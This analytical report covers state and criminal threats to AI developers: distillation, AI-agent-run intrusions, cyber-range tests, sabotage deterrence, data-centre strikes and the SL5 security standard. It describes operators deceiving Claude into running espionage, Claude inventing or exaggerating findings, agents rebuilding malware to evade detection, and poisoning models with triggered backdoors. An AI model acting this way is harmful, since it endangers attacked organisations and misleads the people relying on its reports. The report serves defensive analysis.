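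To find accounts that draw as little attention as Moonshot's, a developer has to link them, for example through shared payment details, network addresses or prompts. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This requires collecting and keeping more data about all users. Some business customers pay for an arrangement under which nobody stores their prompts, usually for good reasons such as medical or legal confidentiality. One reseller that Anthropic investigated used such an arrangement to hide what its customers were asking.

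Developers could also detect these campaigns sooner by sharing a blacklist. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in the same pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, and Zhipu was using models from two American developers at once. But a shared blacklist could shut an innocent customer out of every major model because of one company's mistake, and it would give developers information about their competitors' customers. Developers could limit the harm by sharing technical signs of fraud but not conversations, and by giving people a way to appeal.

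Altered responses carry the worst risk for honest users because they are secret, whereas someone whose account is blocked knows it and can complain. If a developer answered 100 million requests a day and wrongly suspected one honest request in 10,000 (both figures are invented), it would spoil 10,000 honest users' answers a day. Some of those answers would be about medicines or safety-critical code, and the users would have no reason to doubt them. The Chinese companies, by contrast, run quality checks to detect this sort of countermeasure, the agencies report. A developer would do better to alter responses only for accounts that it has already tied to a campaign, or to make changes that leave the answer correct.

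Hiding the reasoning avoids that problem, since the answer stays the same. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts on its developer interface from editing the instructions and messages that come before the reasoning in a long conversation. But honest developers can no longer read the full reasoning to find out why the model made a mistake, and programs that trim old messages to save money may need rewriting. Anthropic does not say how many honest users its defences have blocked or inconvenienced.

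None of these measures deals well with conversations that real users have already had. Some proxy services save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them, and SenseTime bought such transcripts for its training data, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges itself. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers bought conversations much harder to stop than direct attacks. The prompts look legitimate because they come from people who want answers, not training data. A developer that finds a proxy can close it but can't take back the answers already saved.

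## AI-run espionage and the narrowing gap between criminals and states

The Chinese developers in the distillation campaigns wanted Claude's answers as training data for their own models. Other groups, some of which probably work for governments, have used Claude to break into computer networks. They run it as an agent, which carries out a long task by itself while people check in occasionally. Criminals can use the same models, so Anthropic argues that AI is closing the gap between states and small gangs. That is largely true of work done on a computer, but states also have powers that AI models can't provide.

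### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attacks succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), and Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told reporters that as many as four did.

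Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reported in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The operators had told it they were a security firm testing defences. They stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, mostly to approve the next stage.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

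Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers, says only that the group had a "likely China nexus". Outsiders could check very little of this because Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained about this. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get models to follow instructions so reliably when the models so often refuse or mislead other users.

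Beaumont's complaint is still valid because no outside party has been able to confirm who was behind the campaign. Tentler's complaint has become less convincing because models have since done harder work in controlled tests.

### State-linked operations in 2026

Anthropic published technical traces for several cases in its September 2026 report, which covers operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involved a Russian espionage group. Anthropic says its evidence fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, the hackers who read Microsoft executives' email. Microsoft had also described the method behind the group's attacks on hotel guests in July, so the account doesn't rest entirely on Anthropic's word.

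The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole email from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-parts makers, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. People chose the targets, but AI did much of the remaining work, including sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

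When a security product recognised one of the group's tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until the product no longer recognised it. This weakens one of the better defences against states, which is to expose their tools so that they must pay to replace them. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of exposing a $500,000 tool raised the cost of an operation to $270,000. If AI cut the cost of replacement to $5,000 (another invented figure), the total would be only $22,500. Detection would still help the defender remove the intruder, but it would add little to the cost of the next attack.

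Zero-days are harder to replace than malware, but a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, was looking for them in bulk. Its agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in a single month. They also found several previously unknown flaws in a major commercial product for detecting intruders, which the group confirmed in its own lab. The group targeted about fifty organisations and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

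It is unclear whether this was a state operation. Anthropic calls it espionage, and some of what the group collected matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic names no agency behind it. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The intrusions they carried out by hand all hit victims inside China, which is odd for foreign espionage. They may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio that the state would later want to buy.

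### The same tools in other hands

Criminals and activists ran operations of a similar size. The figures for 2026 all come from Anthropic.

| Attacker | Targets | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected Chinese state group, 2025 | About 30 | Up to four break-ins |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone technology, identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | About 50 | Student and citizen records, previously unknown software flaws |
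| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | No total published | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, and the data of about 200 client organisations through another |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 | Access inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking extortion group | About 30 AI companies in four days, among others | An AI supplier's access keys, but not the unreleased Claude model it wanted |

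The activist, working alone for about a month with stolen access keys, broke into a third of the targets, while the suspected state group broke into at most 13% of its targets in 2025. But the activist attacked political parties, media and think tanks, which are usually easier to break into than large technology companies, so the difference is weak evidence of skill.

The extortion group in the last row is the most relevant to AI developers. It had robbed hotel-booking and financial platforms, then turned to AI companies and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not released. Every attempt failed. A thief of model weights would need a data centre and probably a buyer, but a gang that just wants to use a powerful model needs only a supplier or tester with access.

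Anthropic concludes from these cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals, and that intent now distinguishes them more than sophistication does. However, the company picked its most notable cases, and it sees only attackers who use Claude. A state can keep its best work off an American company's servers, so the cases may make states and individuals look more alike than they are. Anthropic also found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

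Britain's NCSC has seen part of the same trend, reporting a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Many attackers combined ready-made software, which security testers had designed for their own work, with cheap open models or illegally resold access. One such package, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission. But the NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. The tools gave them speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost.

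### Ten times as much work for everyone

If a model does a share *s* of the work in an operation, the same people can run

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as many operations. That is five times as many at 80% and ten times at 90%. Suppose a state's staff could run 100 serious operations a year and a gang's could run two. With AI doing 90% of the work, the state could run 1,000 and the gang 20. The state would still run fifty times as many, so in relative terms the gap would not have narrowed at all.

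A single company cares less about the ratio than about whether it is one of the gang's twenty targets. In the past, most gangs could not put ten skilled people on an intrusion for months. If two people and AI agents can do the same work, the gang can attempt an intrusion that only larger groups could attempt before.

Real gains are probably smaller than the formula implies. The 10% of the work left to people may include the hardest decisions, and people must also check for claims the model has made up. The formula also assumes that the state and the gang have equally good models. A state can run models on its own chips, where no developer can monitor or ban it.

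### A hardened network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a better test of the claim on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate way in.

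The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login, and had to take administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

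Progress has been very fast. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI later reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models had found unplanned routes through a stronger network.

Even so, Zero Energy was easier than a well-run company's network in some ways. The machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching for alarms or responding to them. In a real company, fifteen hours might be long enough for the security team to notice the attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first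 breaking into the outer machines. All 23 successful runs were on the same network, so they are better evidence of how reliably the models could beat that network than of how many others they could beat.

AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off. Ordinary customers can't use them that way, but a state could if it stole the weights and trained out the refusals. The result therefore gives a rough idea of what a thief would gain from a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which is the ability to attack many networks at once for a few hundred dollars each, plus the cost of the chips.

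AI models may still fall short of the best human teams. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, covers tests in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as Hard, but none of those it rates as Elite. If the Elite challenges resemble the work of top intelligence services, those services keep a technical lead for now. That lead may not last, because GPT-6 Astra's score on the Hard challenges was more than double its predecessor's.

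A gang is more likely to use an open model, which it can download and run without anyone's permission. In AISI tests, open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on a test network called The Last Ones, according to *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's older Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not it succeeded. The US standards agency NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the same network in one of ten attempts.

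If the seven-month lag holds, criminals could have an open model able to beat a network like Zero Energy by mid-2027. AISI has warned that its earlier measurements of the lag do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

### Twelve hours at Anthropic

According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), a small company called Cathedral showed in October 2026 that its AI agents could get into the AI developer's business systems through other companies' software in under 12 hours. Cathedral ran the agents under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find and report flaws. The start-up was founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and sells AI security tools to the US government and to businesses.

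The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the Washington Post's account in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral's researchers reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal Slack messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic said the researchers also had access to some customers' and partners' business contacts and basic user account records. They did not reach the model weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or users' conversations with Claude.

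Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. The 12 hours apparently don't include those days. As in the other break-ins, the intruders failed to breach a well-defended target directly and got in through a supplier.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American business, because flaws in ordinary office software had exposed one of the country's most advanced companies. It said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported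 it, and that it cut off access the same day.

Each side has something to sell or protect. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, that outside software causes trouble for every company, and that Anthropic could have managed it better.

Anthropic's separation of its business systems from its model weights seems to have worked, at least against an attacker who stopped and filed a report. But what Cathedral saw would have been very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Messages about advanced models might contain research secrets, and salary records could help a recruiter choose which engineer to approach. Same-day detection limits the damage, but a spy could copy many messages in the hours before being detected.

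### What still takes a state

The Microsoft cases suggested that states differ from gangs mainly in persistence and in how they choose targets. AI lets attackers persist with little human effort. The Russian group had scheduled jobs that renewed its stolen access automatically, and the Changsha group's agents kept searching for flaws while their owners were away. A gang can now do the same, and keeping agents in a network for a year costs little, but most criminals need income and will want to profit sooner.

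Spying from inside a company is much harder to automate. A model can write a convincing message to an engineer and perhaps help a fake applicant through a video interview, but it can't take a job at a chip laboratory and earn colleagues' trust over several years, or offer the engineer's family protection in another country. A gang could bribe someone, as Lapsus$ tried to, but it has less to offer than a state and little to threaten beyond violence or exposure.

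Gangs can also break into suppliers, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, but a state can own a supplier or order it to cooperate. A state can also use its legal powers to benefit from other people's use of AI, which no gang can do. China requires providers of network products to report flaws in their products to the government within two days of learning of them, so when researchers use AI agents to find more flaws and tell the providers, the government learns of them too. A gang's agents might disable a building's cameras, but someone still has to enter the building, and only a government can send soldiers.

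Criminals also risk arrest each time they attack. Even if an AI agent carries out the attack from rented servers, police can still arrest the person running it. British police arrested members of Lapsus$ within days of its attack on Microsoft. Russian intelligence officers who stay in Russia face little more than sanctions and an indictment. But a criminal gang that Moscow tolerates has much the same protection, as long as it remains useful or leaves Russian victims alone.

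### A defender who planned only for criminals

In the opening example, better defences protected a company because each attempt cost the gang $40,000 and brought in only $12,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the gang makes an average of $7,000 per attempt. To make the attack unprofitable again, the company would have to reduce the gang's chance of success from 2% to below 0.83%. Being a less attractive target than its neighbours may also no longer protect a company, because the gang could afford to attack all of them.

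The NCSC has told organisations to reassess their risk after the AISI result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advises them to put fewer systems on the internet and install security updates within hours. Many companies take weeks, partly because an update can break something else. An AI developer would also need to check which outside tools can read its internal messages, and guard its access keys for AI models as carefully as its administrators' passwords.

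These measures also block a state's easier routes. They do not protect against a bribed engineer or a backdoored chip, so upgrading defences against AI-equipped gangs does not by itself prepare a developer for a state. A developer also can't tell from an intruder's skill whether they are a criminal or a spy, since the Russian intelligence service guessed a password and undergraduates found zero-days. During an incident, it is safer to look at what the intruder is searching for, and to assume a state is involved if they are after research or weights.

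### What AI does for the defence

Defenders can search for flaws with the same models, and they have the advantage of being able to read their own source code, test their own systems without hiding, and fix what they find. In November, AI found security flaws in internet-connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could, according to *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026). Wiz, a Google subsidiary, has offered free AI scanning to operators of railways, hospitals and other essential services, according to *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals* (Geller, 2026).

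Frontier developers are especially well placed to use AI for defence because they have their best models before anyone else. At $168 a run, a nightly attack on a copy of the company's network would cost about $61,000 a year, less than the salary of one good security engineer. Agents could also read the access logs that nobody has time to review, which might shorten intrusions like the BRICKSTORM ones that lasted more than a year.

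The number of fixes is already rising. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to a speech by the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But a patch protects only those who install it, and it also reveals where the flaw was. An attacker's AI agent can study the patch and build an attack while a hospital is still waiting for a quiet weekend to restart its servers.

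Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that to support this he cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can let an agent try anything, because someone else bears the loss if it crashes a server. A defender's agent that switches off the wrong server may stop a factory, so managers want a person to approve its actions, which gives the attacker more time.

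A defensive agent also needs wide access to be useful. An intruder who takes control of it might gain the access of a senior administrator. One of the groups in Anthropic's report had already tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into handing over its keys. A company could let such an agent read logs and propose changes but not make them, though it would then lose some of the speed it wanted the agent for.

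## Sabotage of AI projects by states

An intruder in an AI developer's network could corrupt the data for the next model or delete a month's work instead of copying anything. Criminals also do damage, but usually to get paid. A ransomware gang, for example, encrypts a hospital's files and then sells the key. The gang gains almost nothing from the damage if the hospital refuses to pay, so the damage has to be reversible and the hospital has to know about it.

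A state can gain from the damage itself. If its laboratories are a year behind a rival's, delaying the rival by six months halves the gap. The damage can be permanent, and the victim need never learn that anyone caused it. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin at destructive speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, with no ransom demand, before security researchers identified it in 2010.

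### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a theory of deterrence based on sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

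The theory concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to come from AI systems that do AI research without human help. A government that sees a rival approaching this point has to fear that the rival will lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or will keep control and use the AI to invent decisive military technology, such as a way to locate every nuclear submarine. The researchers expect the government to attack the project rather than accept either risk.

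They also think the attack would succeed. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still attack it. They argue that once governments understand this, none will make an all-out bid for dominance, because each will expect its rivals to disable the project first.

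Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of actions that a rival could take. The last column is an inference from their descriptions.

| Step | Examples | Would the victim know? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, getting into their phones | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often, stealing the weights | Perhaps never |
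| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking a data centre or its power plant | Yes, though perhaps not who did it |
| Physical attack | Striking the data centre or its power plant | Yes |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for defences. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify large AI data centres. They would also put data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos.

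The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act against an AI project that may become dangerous later. A closer precedent, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, is the American debate in the early 1960s about whether to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States sometimes attack a weaker country's nuclear programme, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but MAIM has to work between nuclear powers.

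### Would the threat work?

To stop a dangerous project, a government has to notice it in time. Satellites can find a big data centre but can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model. The strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues relies on spies to find this out, and they think a single zero-day in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. The Cathedral break-in, in which researchers reached Anthropic's internal messages about advanced models, suggests they are right about ordinary office systems. It is less clear that spies would recognise a breakthrough in training methods if only a dozen people knew of it.

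Red lines are also hard to draw. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that assists researchers from fully autonomous AI research, and worry mainly about the latter, but companies are likely to move gradually from one to the other. A laboratory where people still approve one decision in ten could fit either category. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028.

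Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments should make the escalation ladder clear in advance and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Eventually, AI systems might examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, an idea they call speculative. These suggestions are sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM can stabilise the situation without long treaty negotiations. Rivals would have to agree on what inspectors may see and what counts as a violation, and arms-control talks often fail on those points.

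*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which treats deterrence as one promising alternative to a race, raises the objection that sabotage would slow AI progress but not permanently halt it. Suppose a project needs *T* months of undisturbed work, and a rival carries out one successful attack every *k* months, each of which costs the project *d* months. The project then takes

*T* / (1 − *d*/*k*)

months. With invented figures of 12 months' work and an attack every four months that costs two, it takes 24 months. To stop the project for good, each attack would have to undo everything achieved since the last one, so that *d* is at least as large as *k*. The attacks will probably also become less frequent, since the victim closes each route it finds.

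Hendrycks and colleagues could accept most of this. They want the standoff to postpone superintelligence while governments develop ways to check on each other, and they hope it will end in a slow project under international supervision. Their plan therefore depends on whether sabotage delays superintelligence long enough for governments to reach such an agreement. An extra 12 months would be very little time for that, though it could be plenty for a state that only wants to catch up.

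The most serious objection is that deterrence could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary". They want governments to have more cyber weapons so that leaders aren't driven to use missiles. They also want the escalation ladder to be well understood, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of something larger.

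Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But an attack that nobody notices can't deter anyone. And once governments expect hidden attacks, they may blame a rival for a run that failed because of an ordinary bug.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare themselves to analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting nuclear war. But they advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks, and propose measuring progress by the number of critical zero-days that could disable a major AI project. An AI company has to plan for governments that take this advice.

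### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

States have already physically attacked data centres, in a war that had other causes. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones, according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A drone that came down near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, first said that falling "objects" had caused sparks and fire, then confirmed on 2 March that they were drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

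The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes failures of banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. The sites in the Emirates were still not working normally on 11 March.

Six months later, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

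Some of the damage in Bahrain may have occurred after early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later said it had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's data centre there in response to assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain* reported that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility. In July the Guard also claimed a missile strike, in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. AWS did not confirm the strike on its public dashboard, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

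Iran very probably meant to hit the sites in the Emirates. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* rates this as highly likely because Iran's other strikes were fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. An Iranian news agency also published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It is less certain that the first strike in Bahrain was deliberate. Iranian media said it was, but the drone may have been aimed at something else nearby.

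It is much harder to establish whether AI was the reason. The Revolutionary Guard said its purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces, but Just Security found it unclear how bombing a building would do that. Kahn notes reports that the American military used Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence and target identification during its strikes on Iran, but there is no public evidence that Claude ran at these sites. American rules generally require military data to stay in the United States or on its bases, and every Pentagon-only cloud site whose location The Intercept (2026) could give is in the United States.

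The most likely explanation is that Iran was punishing a company it associated with the American military, and that AI was at most one part of the grievance. Iran's stated reasons for the later strikes did not involve AI. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether governments would attack a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence, but they do support the claim that a large data centre is easy to disable. Fences and cameras are meant to stop people on the ground, while cooling units and generators often stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out that an attacker may only need to destroy some of the chillers.

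### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

A state can sabotage an AI project visibly, for example with a drone strike on a building, but it can also damage a model without leaving any obvious sign. One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to teach the model a hidden behaviour. The model acts normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

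In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the general assumption among researchers that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed in documents where a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt.

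About 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably. In the largest training set, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the tokens. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task.

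The result may not apply to the models that states care about most. A frontier model with a trillion weights would be nearly eighty times the size of the largest in the study. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one, such as writing insecure code for one customer, might need many more examples. The researchers put the poison straight into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters. Further training might also weaken the effect.

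The finding that the number of poisoned documents need not grow in proportion to the training data probably matters more for amateurs than for states. If the number did have to grow that way, as previously assumed, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (an invented but plausible figure) would need about 14,400 poisoned documents instead of 250. Producing them would be a lot of work for one person but not for an intelligence service with its own websites. A state's main advantage is access, since it can recruit someone who prepares the data, buy a firm that supplies training examples, or steal documents that describe how the filters work.

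### Why a silent change may suit a state better than theft

A state that steals a rival's model still has to find the chips to run it, and the rival still has the original. If the state secretly alters the model instead, the rival pays all the costs of running it and distributes the altered version to its own customers. For example, an altered coding model could leave a small flaw in a login system whenever a prompt names a certain defence contractor. Each flaw would look like an ordinary programming mistake, and the state could exploit them for years.

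Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers who covertly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The developer loses the money spent on the run, but it might lose more by drawing the wrong conclusion. If the run was a test of a promising new method, the researchers may wrongly abandon the method, which could set them back further than a fire in the data centre.

Hidden changes also have drawbacks for the attacker. The developer may replace the model within months, and the change may not survive the training of the next one. The state can't easily test the change without a copy of the model, so it may want to steal the weights anyway. Its own citizens and companies may use the altered model, and another country could discover the trigger and exploit it. A state that badly needs a good model of its own is still better off stealing one.

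### What changes for the defender

Preventing theft mainly requires a developer to keep its model weights from leaving its systems. To defend against sabotage too, it must also verify that no one has altered or replaced the weights and be able to keep operating if it loses a site.

Checking whether a finished model has been altered is fairly easy. When training ends, the developer computes and signs a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Every machine can then check its copy against the signed hash before running it. Different people should hold the model and the signing key, or one insider could alter the model and sign a new hash. But the hash only shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the poisoned model will still pass the check.

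Protecting training is much harder. The developer can record where every batch of data came from, run only signed code, and repeat parts of the run on separate machines to compare the results. But small differences between runs are normal, and a careful saboteur could disguise tampering as one of them. Thiergart and colleagues propose quarantining all outside data until it passes automated checks and human review, but they concede that the best available methods can't reliably detect poisoning by a sophisticated attacker.

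Backups can help against both the destruction of model weights and secret changes to them. A cloud region usually has several zones with separate power supplies, so a fire in one should not stop the others. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out the limits of this arrangement when an attacker destroys several sites in the same region. Keeping a copy of the weights on another continent costs little, though the developer should encrypt it and store the key elsewhere in case someone steals the copy. The developer also needs to keep old copies, because a backup system will copy a secret change to every site.

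Spare computing capacity is far more expensive than a backup copy of a model. A developer could restore a lost model in an afternoon, but might wait a year or more for a new data centre and the chips to fill it. It may be worth splitting a large cluster between sites, even though that slows training, and protecting the cooling and power equipment as carefully as the servers. The Emirates are reportedly considering underground data centres (Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). Governments are responsible for missile defence, so a company's main protection against air attack is its choice of where to build.

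A developer can also choose whom to serve from each building. According to Just Security, the laws of war require an attacker to treat a data centre as civilian when in doubt, but military use can make it a lawful target. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building then becomes a target, including servers that hold only civilian data. A developer that runs military work beside its main training cluster may therefore give an enemy a legal reason to bomb both. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a state might strike such sites far from the fighting to cut off its enemy's cloud services, so distance alone may not protect them.

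### When good security weakens deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that can stop well-financed terrorist groups. They do not recommend the "high control" approach, under which they list protection against the top-priority programmes of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach that higher level, known as SL5, by 2028 or 2029. If a company reaches SL5, a rival government will find it much harder to see what the company is building or to disrupt the work quietly.

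It would be reckless for a company to leave security weaknesses in place so that foreign governments can check for dangerous projects, because it can't restrict the weaknesses to that use. A flaw in Slack that lets a spy look for signs of superintelligence also exposes research secrets, and a criminal gang with good AI agents may find it too. Stealing the weights is also on the MAIM escalation ladder as a form of covert sabotage, although stealing a dangerous model leaves two states with it instead of one.

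Inspections might give governments the reassurance they now have to get by spying, without leaving the company open to theft. But a company can't negotiate inspections alone, and until governments do, it has little reason to hold back on security. Even an SL5 data centre would remain vulnerable to air strikes, and if that were its only weakness, a government frightened of a rival's project would have to choose between bombing it and letting it finish.

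## What a defence against states would require: the SL5 standard

RAND described an SL5 system as one that should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of a standard for building such a system. Version 0.1 focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and supply contracts, because a company that waits until it needs them will get them too late.

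The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. About 100 people work on its technical questions, including engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and Rob Joyce, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA, though they don't necessarily endorse the draft.

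The standard assumes an attacker in RAND's OC5 category, with about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for an AI company close to fully automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company's models to earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. Much of the design depends on this expectation, because a model that works mainly for its maker can run on a closed network.

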